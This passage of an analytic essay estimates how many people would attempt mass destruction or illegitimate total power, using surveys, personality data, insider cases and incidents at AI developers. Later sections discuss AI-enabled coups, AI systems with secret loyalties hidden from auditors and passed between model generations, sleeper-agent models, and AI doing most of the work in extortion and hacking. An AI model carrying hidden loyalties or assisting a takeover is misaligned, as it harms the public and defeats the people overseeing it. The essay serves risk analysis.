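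The same respondents were much less likely to support burning down society than burning down institutions. In Verasight's *About seven in ten reject the idea that American society should be torn down* (2025), 14 per cent agreed that American society should be "burned to the ground" and 4 per cent agreed strongly. Another survey from almost the same week included the statement about a disaster killing most of humanity. Dannagal Young and Kevin Arceneaux report in Asia Times that fewer than 20 per cent of its 1,600 American respondents agreed with each of the four statements they used, but give no separate figure for that one.

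Four per cent of American adults is about ten million people. START's database contains 125 events in the United States in 34.5 years, most of them far smaller than an attack on society as a whole. Even if police and journalists had missed nine plots out of ten, there would have been roughly one event for every 8,000 people who now agree strongly. Most of those people must mean something else by agreeing, perhaps that they are furious with the government. Petersen and colleagues found the highest need for chaos among racial groups that have faced historical injustice, particularly Black men, and link it to worries about their standing in society. That looks more like grievance than a wish for mass death.

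### Asking the question directly

Hardly anyone has asked a representative sample of people whether they would end humanity. In 2024 a commenter on the forum LessWrong asked other users, in *Thought experiment given a button to terminate all humanity*, whether they would release something that would leave the Earth without life. Two voted yes and three voted no. Five votes are compatible with any true share from about 5 to 85 per cent, and the voters were self-selected users of one forum. YouGov's *Human extinction 2022* (2022) polled 1,747 British adults, but its published questions cover how likely extinction is and whether technology or the environment would cause it, not whether anyone wants it.

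David Althaus, whose work on malevolent leaders is discussed in the previous section, has mentioned running a few pilot surveys on the prevalence of extreme retributivism (the belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer), sadism and the wish to create hell. He said he might publish the results. He knew of no numerical estimate of how many people want to kill everyone, and said he worried more about people who would make the future worse if they gained power.

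In May 2026, YouGov's *Button-Pushing Hypothetical* (2026) asked half its sample of Americans to imagine that everyone in the world privately presses a red or a blue button. If more than half press blue, everybody survives. Otherwise, only those who pressed red survive. Nineteen per cent chose red, 64 per cent chose blue and the rest were unsure. Pressing red guarantees one's own survival, and nobody would die if everyone did it. The poll therefore measures how far people trust others to press blue, and how much they would risk for those who do, but not whether they want anyone dead. The other half of the sample had the same choice in purple and yellow, and 24 per cent chose the safe button. With about 550 people in each half, that difference could be due to chance.

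Questions about absolute power are no better. In the McCourtney poll, 7 per cent of Americans thought a dictatorship could be a good thing in certain circumstances. People who would accept a dictator would not necessarily like to be one, so a survey about willingness to seize power would have to include a question about whether respondents would like to be dictators themselves.

### How common the dark traits are

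Psychologists have much more data on personality. But the traits vary by degree, so the share of people who "have" one depends on where a researcher sets the cutoff.

Psychopathy combines callousness and manipulation with impulsive or antisocial behaviour. Sanz-García and colleagues (2021) studied it by pooling 16 samples with 11,497 adults, mostly from Western countries. Trull and colleagues (2010) assessed narcissistic personality disorder through interviews with 43,093 Americans, and Winsper and colleagues (2020) later combined that study with others. Sadism has no comparable diagnosis, so the figure below is the share of people who agreed with one statement in a dataset that Moshagen and colleagues released in 2024. The dataset covers more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries who answered a 16-item questionnaire on what the dark traits have in common.

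| Trait | Instrument and cut-off | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy (Sanz-García and colleagues) | All instruments together, each with its own cut-off | 4.5% (range 1.6–7.9%) |
| Psychopathy (Sanz-García and colleagues) | Psychopathy Checklist–Revised, scored by an assessor; the usual cut-off is 30 points out of 40 | 1.2% (range 0–3.7%) |
| Narcissistic personality disorder (Trull and colleagues) | Five of nine symptoms, at least one of them causing problems at work or with other people | 6.2% |
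| Narcissistic personality disorder (Trull and colleagues) | Five of nine symptoms, all of them causing distress or impairment | 1.0% |
| Narcissistic personality disorder (Winsper and colleagues) | Several studies pooled | 1.9% (range 0.1–5.6%) |
| Sadistic wish (Moshagen and colleagues) | Agrees or strongly agrees that they would like to make some people suffer, even at the price of going to hell with them | 16.7% |

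The two figures from Trull and colleagues come from the same interviews, yet one is six times the other. The stricter rule also excludes the people who matter most here, because a narcissist who is happy with himself and successful at work has no impairment to report. The Psychopathy Checklist has a similar weakness. Critics say it gives too much weight to criminal behaviour, so it would tend to miss a callous person who stays out of trouble.

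The sadism question is even vaguer because it refers to "some people". A respondent thinking of the man who killed her brother would agree for very different reasons from one thinking of his neighbours. More than a fifth of the same respondents said they would take a punch if somebody they disliked received two. Neither answer implies a wish to harm strangers, let alone billions of them.

These traits are also poor predictors of extreme acts. If 4.5 per cent of the world's adults were psychopaths, there would have been an average of about 200 million psychopaths since 1990. START's database contains 84 CBRN events by lone individuals in that time. Even if a different psychopath had been behind each one, that would be only about one psychopath in 2.4 million. Most of the perpetrators might not be psychopaths either. If 5 per cent of people had a certain trait and were ten times as likely as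 everyone else to attempt mass destruction, they would still account for only about a third of the attempts, because everyone else outnumbers them 19 to 1.

Some evidence suggests that the attitudes go together. Among the German speakers, need for chaos correlated at 0.46 with scores on the dark traits questionnaire and at 0.48 with believing that political violence can be justified. The larger correlation means that one score accounts for about 23 per cent of the variation in the other. But the same people gave all these answers in one session, and nobody followed them to see who became violent.

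The traits might be more useful for comparing groups. Maier and colleagues (2022) gave a six-item questionnaire to candidates for German state parliaments, who scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students on a five-point scale. Students are a poor stand-in for the general public, but if the difference holds up, people who seek office differ from other people, which would be a reason to think the rate of takeovers among leaders is too high for the general public.

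### Careless answers and rare attitudes

Some respondents click at random, and a small number of them can produce more yes answers than a rare attitude does. If nobody wants to end humanity, but 2 per cent of respondents answer a yes/no question about it at random and everyone else answers truthfully, about half of the random answers will be yes. About 1 per cent of the sample will then have said that they want to end humanity.

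If one person in 10,000 really does want it, a sample of 10,000 would include about 100 yes answers from careless respondents and one from a sincere respondent. The total would be 1.01 per cent instead of 1.00. Detecting that difference reliably would take a sample of about four million people. It would also require knowing the share of careless respondents almost exactly, since an error of 0.02 percentage points in that share could produce or hide the entire effect.

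Assuming that 2 per cent of survey respondents answer carelessly is not pessimistic. In a study by Arceneaux and colleagues, the Medium Chaos group made up 17 per cent of the American sample and 15 per cent of the British one. People in this group tended to choose the middle of other scales too, and those in the United States and Britain often admitted that they did not take surveys seriously. The researchers mostly left the group out of their analysis.

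Attention checks catch only some of the people who give false answers. Bertrams and Krispenz told participants to pick a particular answer out of five, and excluded the five people who picked another. Someone clicking at random would pass this check one time in five, so five failures suggest that about one random clicker remained among the other 817 participants. On a yes/no question, that would still produce a false yes from roughly one respondent in 1,300, or about eight for every sincere yes in the example above. The check doesn't catch jokers, who read the question carefully and choose the most outrageous answer. Bertrams and Krispenz also asked participants whether they had taken part seriously, and three said no, but a committed joker could lie about that too.

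Random clicking does not explain the larger figures. Three of the scale's seven options express agreement, so 32 per cent of Verasight's respondents would have had to answer at random to produce the 14 per cent who wanted society burned to the ground. Most of that 14 per cent probably read the question and chose to agree. But agreeing with a survey statement takes little effort and has no consequences. The researchers behind the scale acknowledged this in an early paper, quoted in Columbia Journalism Review's *Chaos theory*, where they described their results as thoughts and behaviours that people are "motivated to entertain when they sit alone" at a computer. Someone who enjoys the idea of destruction while answering a survey could still be horrified by an actual fire.

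### Using the answers anyway

Nearly all the errors in surveys push the numbers up, so surveys can give a loose upper bound. If 4 per cent of Americans strongly agree that society should be burned to the ground, the share who would do it is almost certainly below 4 per cent. This bound rules out little, since the estimates from recorded attempts are thousands or millions of times lower. A direct yes/no question about ending humanity, with good attention checks, might bring the bound down to a few in a thousand, but careless answers would stop it from going much lower.

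Surveys with a high rate of error can still show differences between groups if the error is the same in each group, but often it isn't. Among men without a degree, Arceneaux and colleagues' model puts 35 per cent of British millennials and 11 per cent of British baby boomers in the Medium Chaos group. For Americans the figures are 25 and 9 per cent. If young people take surveys less seriously, that may explain some of the age gap in the McCourtney poll.

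Surveys are more promising for tracking change over time, because a pollster who repeats the same question to the same kind of sample would make much the same errors each time. A sudden rise would then be informative even if the level was meaningless. Individuals' scores also change. When Petersen and colleagues retested some of their respondents between five weeks and ten months later, the correlations between the two scores were about 0.7. This fits their view that the need for chaos depends partly on circumstances, and it is relevant to Ćirković's warning that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed list of people. But careless answering would also lower the correlations.

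The obvious objection to these measures is that dangerous people lie. Somebody planning a massacre has good reason to tick "strongly disagree", and there is evidence that people with strong dark traits tend to conceal them. One participant in the LessWrong discussion, who had voted no, advised anyone who meant to press the button to do so silently. Survey researchers have a method for sensitive questions in which each respondent secretly tosses a coin, says yes if it lands heads and answers truthfully if it lands tails, so that a yes incriminates nobody. But the coin adds so much noise that an estimate from 1,000 respondents would be uncertain by about six percentage points either way, which is too imprecise to measure an attitude that one person in 10,000 holds.

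Concealment makes surveys nearly useless for finding dangerous individuals, but it affects the upper bound less. The 4 per cent figure would be too low only if more people hid a wish to destroy society than claimed one without meaning it. That would require millions of people to be hiding such a wish in the United States alone.

The same defence does not work for illegitimate total power. Polls have asked whether dictatorship can be good rather than whether the respondent would like to be the dictator, so there is no figure to use as a bound. The number of people who would hide the ambition could also be much larger, given that roughly one national leader in ten has carried out a takeover. Some could deny the ambition without lying, because a man who believes that only he can save his country could sincerely say he has no wish to be a tyrant.

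## People who already hold dangerous access, including staff at AI developers

Some people's jobs give them the means to kill hundreds of others. These insiders have authorised access to a dangerous capability, such as an airliner, a nuclear weapon or a deadly pathogen. Surveys record what people say about destruction and power, but insiders are the best evidence of what people do when they have the means, because researchers can estimate how many there are and serious misuse is hard to hide. Employers select and monitor them, however, so the public might behave worse with the same access.

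### Pilots who crash airliners on purpose

According to Insurance Journal (2022), pilots have deliberately crashed eight airliners, if the loss of a China Eastern jet in March 2022 was intentional. The count excludes terrorism, including the attacks of 11 September 2001. Four of the crashes happened before 2013 and killed 389 people, which matches the combined toll of the Japan Air Lines (1982), Royal Air Maroc (1994), SilkAir (1997) and EgyptAir (1999) crashes. The other four were a Mozambican flight in 2013, Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 in 2014, a Germanwings flight in 2015 and the China Eastern flight, and they killed 554 people.

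Investigators disagree about some of these crashes. *Commercial Aircraft-Assisted Suicide Accident Investigations Re-Visited* (2023) reports that American investigators considered the SilkAir and EgyptAir crashes intentional, while the Indonesian and Egyptian authorities did not. The Malaysian government's inquiry into Flight 370 found that somebody had probably flown it off course on purpose, but its report does not identify who or why. China has published no final report on the China Eastern crash, but American data released in May 2026 support the theory of a deliberate act, according to Insurance Journal's *Fatal 2022 China Plane Crash Points to Midflight Fuel Cutoff* (2026).

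The crash of an Air India jet in June 2025, which killed 260 people, may be a ninth case. The same article reports that investigators increasingly suspect a pilot. A year after the crash, India TV News' *Pilot error or electronic failure?* (2026) still treated the cause as unresolved. In August 2026, *Indien* (2026), on the German aviation site aero.de, reported that India was moving away from the theory that the plane's fuel switches had malfunctioned, though there was still no full report.

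AOPA, an American pilots' association, gives an estimate of 382,000 commercial aviation pilots worldwide in 2025. There were far fewer in the 1980s. If the average from 1982 to 2025 was 200,000, there were 8.8 million pilot-years in that period, and eight crashes would be one per 1.1 million pilot-years. Leaving out SilkAir, EgyptAir, Flight 370 and China Eastern would halve the rate, and adding Air India would raise it by an eighth. With today's number of pilots, the rate based on eight crashes implies a deliberate crash about every three years. CAE's *Aviation Talent Forecast* (2025) puts commercial traffic at 100,000 flights a day, so one crash every three years would be roughly one flight in 100 million.

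Pilot murder-suicide caused four crashes in the 31 years before 2013 and four in the 13 years from 2013 to 2025. If there were 150,000 pilots on average in the earlier period and 320,000 in the later one, the rates are almost the same, at one crash per 1.2 million pilot-years and one per 1.0 million. Murder-suicide accounts for a growing share of airline deaths mainly because accidents have become so rare.

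Over a 30-year career, about one pilot in 37,000 would deliberately crash an airliner. Per person-year, pilots were about 1,700 times as likely to do this as adults in general were to be responsible for a lone-actor CBRN event in START's data. Most of the attacks in that data killed nobody, while the eight deliberate crashes killed 118 people on average. Airlines screen pilots for mental illness and drug use, so pilots are unlikely to be unusually murderous, and their access to airliners probably explains most of the gap.

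Pilots who do this are also the clearest real examples of people who, like Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, accept their own ruin in order to kill others. But most suicidal pilots don't try to kill anyone else. *Suicide and Murder-Suicide Involving Aircraft* (Kenedi et al., 2016) found 65 cases in which a pilot died alone and 13 (about one in six of the total) in which a pilot killed or tried to kill others. The contributing factors included legal and financial trouble, conflict at work, mental illness and broken relationships. Some of the 13 chose their targets for personal reasons. One flew into the apartment block where his ex-wife lived, and another into an American tax office. Nothing in the review suggests that any of them wanted to kill as many people as possible, let alone everybody.

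The true number of pilot suicides is probably higher, at least for small aircraft. Kenedi and colleagues note that American investigators seem to recognise a suicide only when the proof is overwhelming. In 37 crashes they judged to be suicides, 51 per cent of the pilots had left a note, compared with 15 to 38 per cent of people who kill themselves in general. If pilots leave notes as often as other people do, and investigators recognised every case with a note, the real number was between 50 and 125. Investigators examine airliner crashes much more thoroughly, so they should miss fewer suicides there.

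Colleagues have prevented some of the harm. Five of the six airline pilots in the review acted after the rest of the crew had left the cockpit. The sixth was the captain of the Japan Air Lines flight in 1982, and his crew wrestled the controls from him. Twenty-four people died, but 147 survived. After the Germanwings crash, European regulators recommended always having at least two people in the cockpit. That does not guarantee safety. Chinese media reported that three pilots were in the China Eastern cockpit, and experts told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that there appeared to have been a struggle for control.

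Screening has done less to prevent deliberate crashes. According to a 2022 Insurance Journal article, 4 to 8 per cent of pilots have contemplated suicide, about the same share as in the general population. That would be 15,000 to 31,000 of today's pilots, whereas a deliberate crash happens once every three years. In 2015, an American advisory panel found "no convincing evidence" that screening for suicidal tendencies would prevent such crashes.

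### People with access to nuclear weapons and materials

The United States screens everyone who works with its nuclear weapons through the Personnel Reliability Program, which began in the early 1960s. The congressional audit agency GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992) puts the total at about 66,500 people in 1990. Each had to pass a security investigation, a medical review and an interview, and supervisors were supposed to keep evaluating them. The programme permanently removed fewer than 4 per cent a year, or at most about 2,700 people.

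Removals from nuclear weapons duty numbered about 5,000 a year in the mid-1980s, for reasons that included drug and alcohol abuse, negligence, criminal convictions and poor health (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1985). *Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1986) attributes 1,400 removals in one year to substance abuse. These figures measure unreliability rather than malice, since people who drink on duty may cause an accident but seldom want a nuclear war.

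No one has detonated a nuclear weapon without authority. If the programme averaged 80,000 people until 1990 and 17,000 after that, Americans have spent about three million person-years in nuclear weapons jobs. With no cases in that time, the usual 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the rate is one per million person-years. Airline pilots crash on purpose at about that rate, so the record does not show that nuclear personnel are any safer than pilots. Engineers also designed the weapons so that nobody could use one alone, which means someone willing to may never have had the chance.

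The checks on the people themselves were weaker. A Pentagon official told GAO that supervisors rarely learned of problems from colleagues' reports. One Navy sailor killed himself on guard duty after talking about suicide and reincarnation. His companions said they had not reported it because he was always joking. Another sailor carried an unauthorised handgun, drank heavily and said that he would have no problem killing anyone. None of this reached his supervisors, and he killed three people and then himself. Abrams describes an Army missile battalion in which 23 certified members used drugs but kept their positions for lack of hard evidence. He also cites a 1963 finding that the most dangerous situations in the Navy involved people who had shown no sign of mental disturbance when they started their sensitive duties.

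Theft of nuclear material is more common than attempts to use a weapon. Bunn and Sagan (2014) point out in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* that insiders committed or helped with every theft whose circumstances are known. They suspect insiders in the remaining cases too, because nobody noticed that the material was missing. Researchers usually count about 20 well-documented thefts or losses of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, most of them since the early 1990s. If 100,000 people worldwide had hands-on access to such material over 30 years, which is only a guess, the rate would be one theft or loss per 150,000 person-years.

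Money seems to have been the usual motive. Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a Russian plant, stole about 1.5 kilograms of enriched uranium in 1992, hoping to sell it and buy a refrigerator and a stove. Bunn and Sagan think many of the insiders who sabotaged nuclear plants meant to send a message to management, not to spread radioactivity. *Scenarios of Insider Threats to Japan's Nuclear Facilities and Materials* (Bunn 2017) describes a case at the Doel-4 power station in Belgium, where somebody wrecked a turbine in 2014. A technician who had passed a background check to work at Doel had earlier left to join jihadists in Syria, so vetting at the time of hiring cannot rule out a later change of belief.

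### Laboratory staff and the anthrax letters

The deadliest biological attack in American history probably came from inside the country's own biodefence programme. A week after the attacks of 11 September 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations, and in October two more were sent to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. The notes praised Allah and threatened America and Israel, and the first ones also advised the reader to take penicillin. Five people died and seventeen others fell ill.

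The FBI spent years investigating the wrong man, Steven Hatfill, a former Army scientist whom the attorney general publicly called a "person of interest" in 2002. The government later paid him a settlement worth about 5.8 million dollars. Investigators then turned to Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines for two decades at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He had helped the FBI examine the letters. Genetic tests linked the spores to a flask in his charge. He killed himself in July 2008, as prosecutors were preparing to charge him.

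The Justice Department closed the case in 2010 and concluded that Ivins had acted alone. Prosecutors proposed that his vaccine programme was failing and that he hoped a scare would rescue it. They never had to prove this in court. More than a hundred people could have had access to material from the flask, and a National Research Council panel found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores had come from. A separate panel, led by a psychiatrist, reported the same year that Ivins's psychiatric history should have disqualified him from a security clearance. Some of his former colleagues still doubt that he did it.

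If the government was right, Ivins was a vetted expert who killed strangers to protect his work. He did not seek mass destruction. Anthrax does not spread from person to person, so the letters could not have started an epidemic. Someone trying to kill as many people as possible would also probably not have recommended an antibiotic.

This fits START's data, in which sophisticated biological cases are extremely uncommon and were all crimes involving insiders. Of the 12 criminals who each killed at least five people with CBRN agents, Binder knows of only one with an advanced education, so killing several people does not require expertise. That one could be Ivins, who had a doctorate, but Binder does not name him.

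Ivins is also a standard example in the study of insider threats, and Bunn (2018) lists him alongside the Army psychiatrist who shot 13 people dead at Fort Hood in 2009. Since the letters, federal law has required everyone with access to the most dangerous pathogens to pass a security check, and 10,000 is a reasonable round figure for the number of such people in the United States. Over the 36 years from 1990 to 2025, that makes 360,000 person-years and one attack. A rate based on one attack is very uncertain, and the 95 per cent range runs from one per 65,000 person-years to one per 14 million. If other countries had four times as many such staff and no similar attack, the central estimate would fall from one per 360,000 person-years to one per 1.8 million.

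### Comparing the groups

| Group and period | Known events | Assumed exposure | Rate per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots, worldwide, 1982–2025 | 8 deliberate crashes, 4 of them disputed or not fully explained | 8.8 million person-years | One per 1.1 million |
| US nuclear-weapons personnel, since the early 1960s | No unauthorised detonation | 3 million | At most about one per million |
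| Staff handling weapons-usable nuclear material, worldwide, 30 years | About 20 thefts or losses | 3 million, a guess | One per 150,000 |
| US staff with dangerous pathogens, 1990–2025 | 1 attack, with the culprit never tried | 360,000 | One per 360,000 |

A rate of about one per million person-years for killing strangers on a large scale fits all three occupations within their wide margins of error. Theft for money is several times more common, even though thieves often get caught. None of the people behind these events is known to have wanted to destroy civilisation, so the known count for mass destruction is zero in every row.

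The pilot comparison is the most reliable because pilots can act alone and an airliner crash never goes unnoticed. But most suicidal people have other ways to die, and crashing a plane full of passengers brings no worldly reward, so the comparison provides little evidence about people who hope to rule. Nuclear personnel work under physical controls that make misuse by one person almost impossible, so their record doesn't show how many would be willing. Laboratory staff can act alone, but an outbreak they caused might look natural, so some attacks could be missing from the record.

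### How many people at AI developers have comparable access

No AI system is known to be capable of a takeover, so nobody at an AI developer yet has the means to carry one out with AI. If such a system is built, people at its developer will have access first. Three groups matter: leaders, who decide what the company builds and for whom; staff who can alter training, which shapes how a system behaves; and staff who can access a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone would need to run the model outside the company's control.

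Developers do not routinely publish how many people hold each position, but the credits in their technical reports give a starting point. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 lists nearly 300 people, DeepSeek's report on its V3 model lists about 200, and Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 lists more than 3,000. These lists include people who only tested the model or wrote about it, and they may leave out engineers who run the computers. If ten developers are at or near the frontier and each has 200 to 500 people who could change a training run, there are 2,000 to 5,000 such people worldwide.

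The number of people who can copy the weights is probably similar, though a company can reduce it much more easily by restricting access to the files. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with a suitable computer can copy them. There are far fewer leaders, perhaps ten per company and 100 in all, counting the chief executive, a handful of senior colleagues and the most influential investors or board members.

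### Theft and sabotage at AI developers so far

The best-documented theft was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. US prosecutors charged him in 2024 with copying confidential files about the chips and software that Google uses to train AI, while he was secretly working with Chinese companies. They later added charges of economic espionage, and a federal jury convicted him in January 2026. He took trade secrets rather than model weights. His case suggests that a foreign state's interests can turn an ordinary employee into a risk.

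The closest case to sabotage of training involved an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The company confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed him for maliciously interfering with a research team's model training, and it then sued him for about a million dollars. It disputed rumours of much larger losses. Chinese media attributed his actions to a dispute over computing resources, and he had no apparent political aim. Even as an intern, he had enough access to disrupt the work of senior researchers.

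Other insiders have changed how a released system behaves. In February 2025 users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, found instructions for it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had made the change without approval. In May another unauthorised change made Grok bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Both changes were in plain text and users noticed them within days, but a change to the training would be much harder to spot.

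Model weights have leaked too, though not through employees of the developers. Meta gave researchers access to its first LLaMA model in 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. The French company Mistral blamed a similar leak in 2024 on an employee of one of its customers. Neither model was capable enough to give someone the means for mass destruction or total power, but in both cases one person with legitimate access was apparently enough to cause the leak.

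Ding, the intern and the two changes to Grok make four events caused by employees. If developers had about 10,000 people in relevant technical positions each year from 2022 to 2025, that is four events in 40,000 person-years, or one per 10,000. The number of staff is a guess, and companies have good reason not to disclose other cases. The rate is roughly a hundred times that of deliberate airline crashes, but the acts were far less serious. They show how often insiders break the rules for money, loyalty or a grievance, and none was an attempt at mass destruction or illegitimate total power.

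### Leaders and AI-enabled coups

Ding and the intern acted against their employers, whereas Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, is mainly about the people in charge. They argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or one person, seize control of a state, even an established democracy. They think the people most likely to try are the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. They assume AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, well beyond the systems that existed when they wrote.

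They identify three risk factors:

1. AI workers could be loyal to a single leader. Even dictators now need soldiers, officials and a working population, and any of these can refuse. Machines that replaced them might obey one person.
2. AI systems could have secret loyalties, meaning hidden dispositions to serve one person or group against their stated purpose.
3. A few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful systems, and use them to plan, persuade, hack or develop weapons while everyone else has something weaker.

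The factors reinforce each other. A head of state with exclusive access could use it to work out how to make military systems loyal, and an executive could use it to hide an AI system's loyalty from auditors. Davidson and colleagues expect executives to be the main source of secret loyalties, particularly in a company that has replaced most of its staff with obedient AI. No human colleague would then need to know, and each generation of systems could pass the loyalty on to the next until some reached the armed forces. They cite "sleeper agents", experimental models that researchers have built to conceal their goals until they have a chance to act, as evidence that this is more than speculation. Those experiments show that a model can hide a goal, but there is no public evidence that anybody has given a working product a secret loyalty.

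Davidson and colleagues describe more modest motives than their title suggests. A president who demands that government AI follow his orders, or an executive who resists ethical limits because they slow the work, may simply want to get things done. Either could later find that the system would support a coup. They also write that leaders might consider seizing power only if a clear opportunity arose. If so, the number of willing leaders depends partly on how easy a coup would be, and safeguards could reduce both the number of attempts and their chance of success.

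Forethought argues that such a coup is possible but does not estimate how often people would attempt one. The obvious reference class is national leaders, roughly one in ten of whom has carried out a takeover. Most of those leaders commanded police and soldiers and governed countries where courts and parliaments were already weak. An AI executive commands no police or soldiers and would be breaking the laws of a strong state. But the scenario depends on AI making up for that lack of force, which would put the executive in a position more like a president's.

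### Why leaders and staff need separate rates

Some pressures affect staff more than leaders. Foreign intelligence services can pay or threaten an engineer, as they have long done with officials and defence workers. Grievances about pay, credit or resources can build up, as they did at ByteDance and, according to prosecutors, at Fort Detrick. Ideology could also matter, since some people who work on AI think it might end humanity and others think it should replace humanity. Anyone who came to believe that a system was about to fall into terrible hands might see stealing or sabotaging it as a public duty, which would be dangerous even without malice.

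Most of the restraints also apply mainly to staff. Employers can check their background, limit their access and dismiss them, although a private company is unlikely to investigate anyone as thoroughly as the nuclear programme did. Colleagues review their work and might notice something odd. They often say nothing, as the American sailors show, but they can intervene when the danger is obvious, as the Japan Air Lines crew did. Engineers who misused their access would also lose a well-paid career and perhaps their freedom, but that would do little to deter someone who has decided to die.

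Ambition probably matters more for leaders than for their staff. Nobody vets a founder, and a leader can often choose or replace the people meant to check them. Leaders have more to lose, but also more to gain, and they may sincerely believe that the world would be safer if they controlled the technology. The main restraints on them are rivals, governments, investors and their own senior engineers, and each could weaken if one company got far ahead or replaced its engineers with AI.

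Staff and leaders need to be considered separately because the estimates for the two groups differ so much. If 5,000 staff misused their access as rarely as airline pilots do, there would be one case in about 220 years. If 100 leaders attempted to seize power as often as national leaders attempt self-coups, there would be more than one attempt a year. The self-coup rate is almost certainly far too high for executives today, who could not hope to succeed. Even at a hundredth of that rate, though, 100 leaders would make an attempt about every 80 years, nearly three times as often as 5,000 staff would misuse their access at the pilots' rate.

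A leader might still need help from staff, which protects everyone else for as long as that need lasts. About a dozen of Aum Shinrikyo's 10,000 members carried out the leader's crimes, so helpers were not hard to find, but a dozen people can also talk, hesitate or make mistakes. Forethought therefore recommends that AI developers make their security strong enough to stop senior executives as well as outsiders, and that several independent groups have access to the most capable systems. It also recommends that companies train AI systems used for AI research to refuse any request to insert a secret loyalty, so that an executive who dismissed every human engineer would still be refused.

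## Whether easier means produce more attempts

All the rates given so far come from a time when hardly anybody could have destroyed civilisation and nobody could have taken over the planet. Some estimates of future risk assume that the rates would stay the same if more people had the means. One estimate in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* carries the past rate of biological attacks forward unchanged, which is right only if people try equally often regardless of how hard the task is.

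Easier means could produce more attempts in two ways. First, more people would have access. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom a critic quotes in *Exaggerating the risks*, points out that this enlarges the pool of people that might include somebody who wants to kill everyone. Attempts could therefore increase even if nobody's behaviour changed. Second, the same person might become more likely to try when trying gets easier, but this is much harder to establish.

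### Expecting to fail

Politics offers some evidence that ease matters, since Jerry Rawlings never tried to outstay his term in Ghana because he expected to fail.

The best measurements come from research on suicide. *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (1988), by Ronald Clarke and Pat Mayhew, examines what amounted to an accidental experiment in England and Wales. In 1963 the gas supplied to homes was poisonous, and more than 40 per cent of suicides involved it. Over the next twelve years the industry changed to a supply with almost no poison in it. Suicides by gas nearly disappeared, and the yearly total for all methods fell from 5,714 to 3,693, although suicide was becoming more common in most of Europe. The fall of 2,021 is close to the number who had been using gas, which suggests that few people switched to another method.

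These figures count deaths, not attempts. British hospitals treated growing numbers of people for overdoses in the same years, so some people may have attempted suicide by less deadly methods. There were also only about one and a half times as many suicides with the poisonous gas supply as without it, and a correction of that size would hardly matter beside the other uncertainties in a base rate. But those households only lost a convenient method, whereas an obedient AI capable of takeover would make a hopeless project feasible, and nobody has measured the effect of a change that large.

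### Finding accomplices

Kallenborn and Ackerman see a "silver lining" in the fact that nearly every way to exterminate humanity currently takes several people, and in most cases all of them must want that outcome.

They do not estimate how much protection this gives, but a rough calculation suggests it could be a lot. Suppose that one adult in a million, or about 5,000 people worldwide, would join a plan to destroy civilisation, and that each of them knows 600 others. If willing people were scattered at random, each would have a 0.06 per cent chance of knowing another. Only about three of the 5,000 would know a possible partner, and a plan that needed five people would almost never get started.

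Willing people read the same books and meet on the same websites, so they find each other more easily than they would by chance. A leader can also create accomplices, as Asahara did with recruits who had come to Aum Shinrikyo for yoga and enlightenment. That took him about five years, and he had one follower murdered for wanting to leave. So the need for accomplices has probably protected people as much by slowing plotters and exposing them to defectors as by making partners hard to find.

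An AI workforce would remove most of this protection, and something similar has already happened in ordinary crime. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a criminal who had used Claude, the company's AI model, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. Anthropic thought this one person had done work that would once have needed a team. In November 2025 it reported that a hacking group, which it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state, had attacked about thirty targets. It estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in only at a few decision points. Some outside security experts thought Anthropic had exaggerated how independently the AI worked. Even if AI did only half as much as Anthropic estimated, the group would have needed far fewer skilled people than it would have without AI.

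Kallenborn and Ackerman call somebody who could inflict such harm alone a "superempowered individual". In 2023 they thought such a person was conceivable, but that a group would find the task much easier. Capable AI labour could shift the advantage to the individual, who doesn't have to persuade accomplices or risk one of them informing the police.

The safeguard could survive in another form if the AI itself refused to help with mass killing, as a human accomplice might. Such a system would refuse every plotter. This works only while nobody can retrain the system or replace it with one that obeys. Kallenborn and Ackerman expect terrorists to ignore safety standards when they build or adapt their own systems.

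### How much people want

Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an AI system trained to imitate people would very probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they had that control, so a system that took control and accepted extinction would be a poor imitation of a human.

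The first half of this argument is weak evidence about what people want. In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter named Matthew pointed out that no human has ever been able to gain total control, so we have "zero data" on what people would do with that ability. A commenter who defended Cohen and Hutter replied that extra resources soon stop being worth much. Someone given ten million dollars would have little reason to take risks to turn it into ten trillion, since investing the money would already make their family comfortable. He added that people want power partly for the praise, and a ruler who killed everybody would have nobody left to give it.

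Matthew agreed that gains diminish, but he would be surprised if fewer than 10 per cent of people would take ten trillion dollars without others' consent, provided they could spend it and would face no penalty. Neither commenter had any data. The 10 per cent figure happens to match the share of national leaders who have carried out a takeover, but taking money is a much milder act than abolishing a parliament.

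The two commenters disagree less than they seem to, because people are deterred by how little they would gain only while the attempt is risky. Let *G* be what somebody would gain from total power, *L* what they would lose if they failed, and *p* the chance of success. A person who weighed only these things would try if *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*. With a one-in-a-thousand chance, the gain would have to be more than 999 times the loss. With a nine-in-ten chance, it would have to be more than a ninth of the loss, so even a small gain might be enough.

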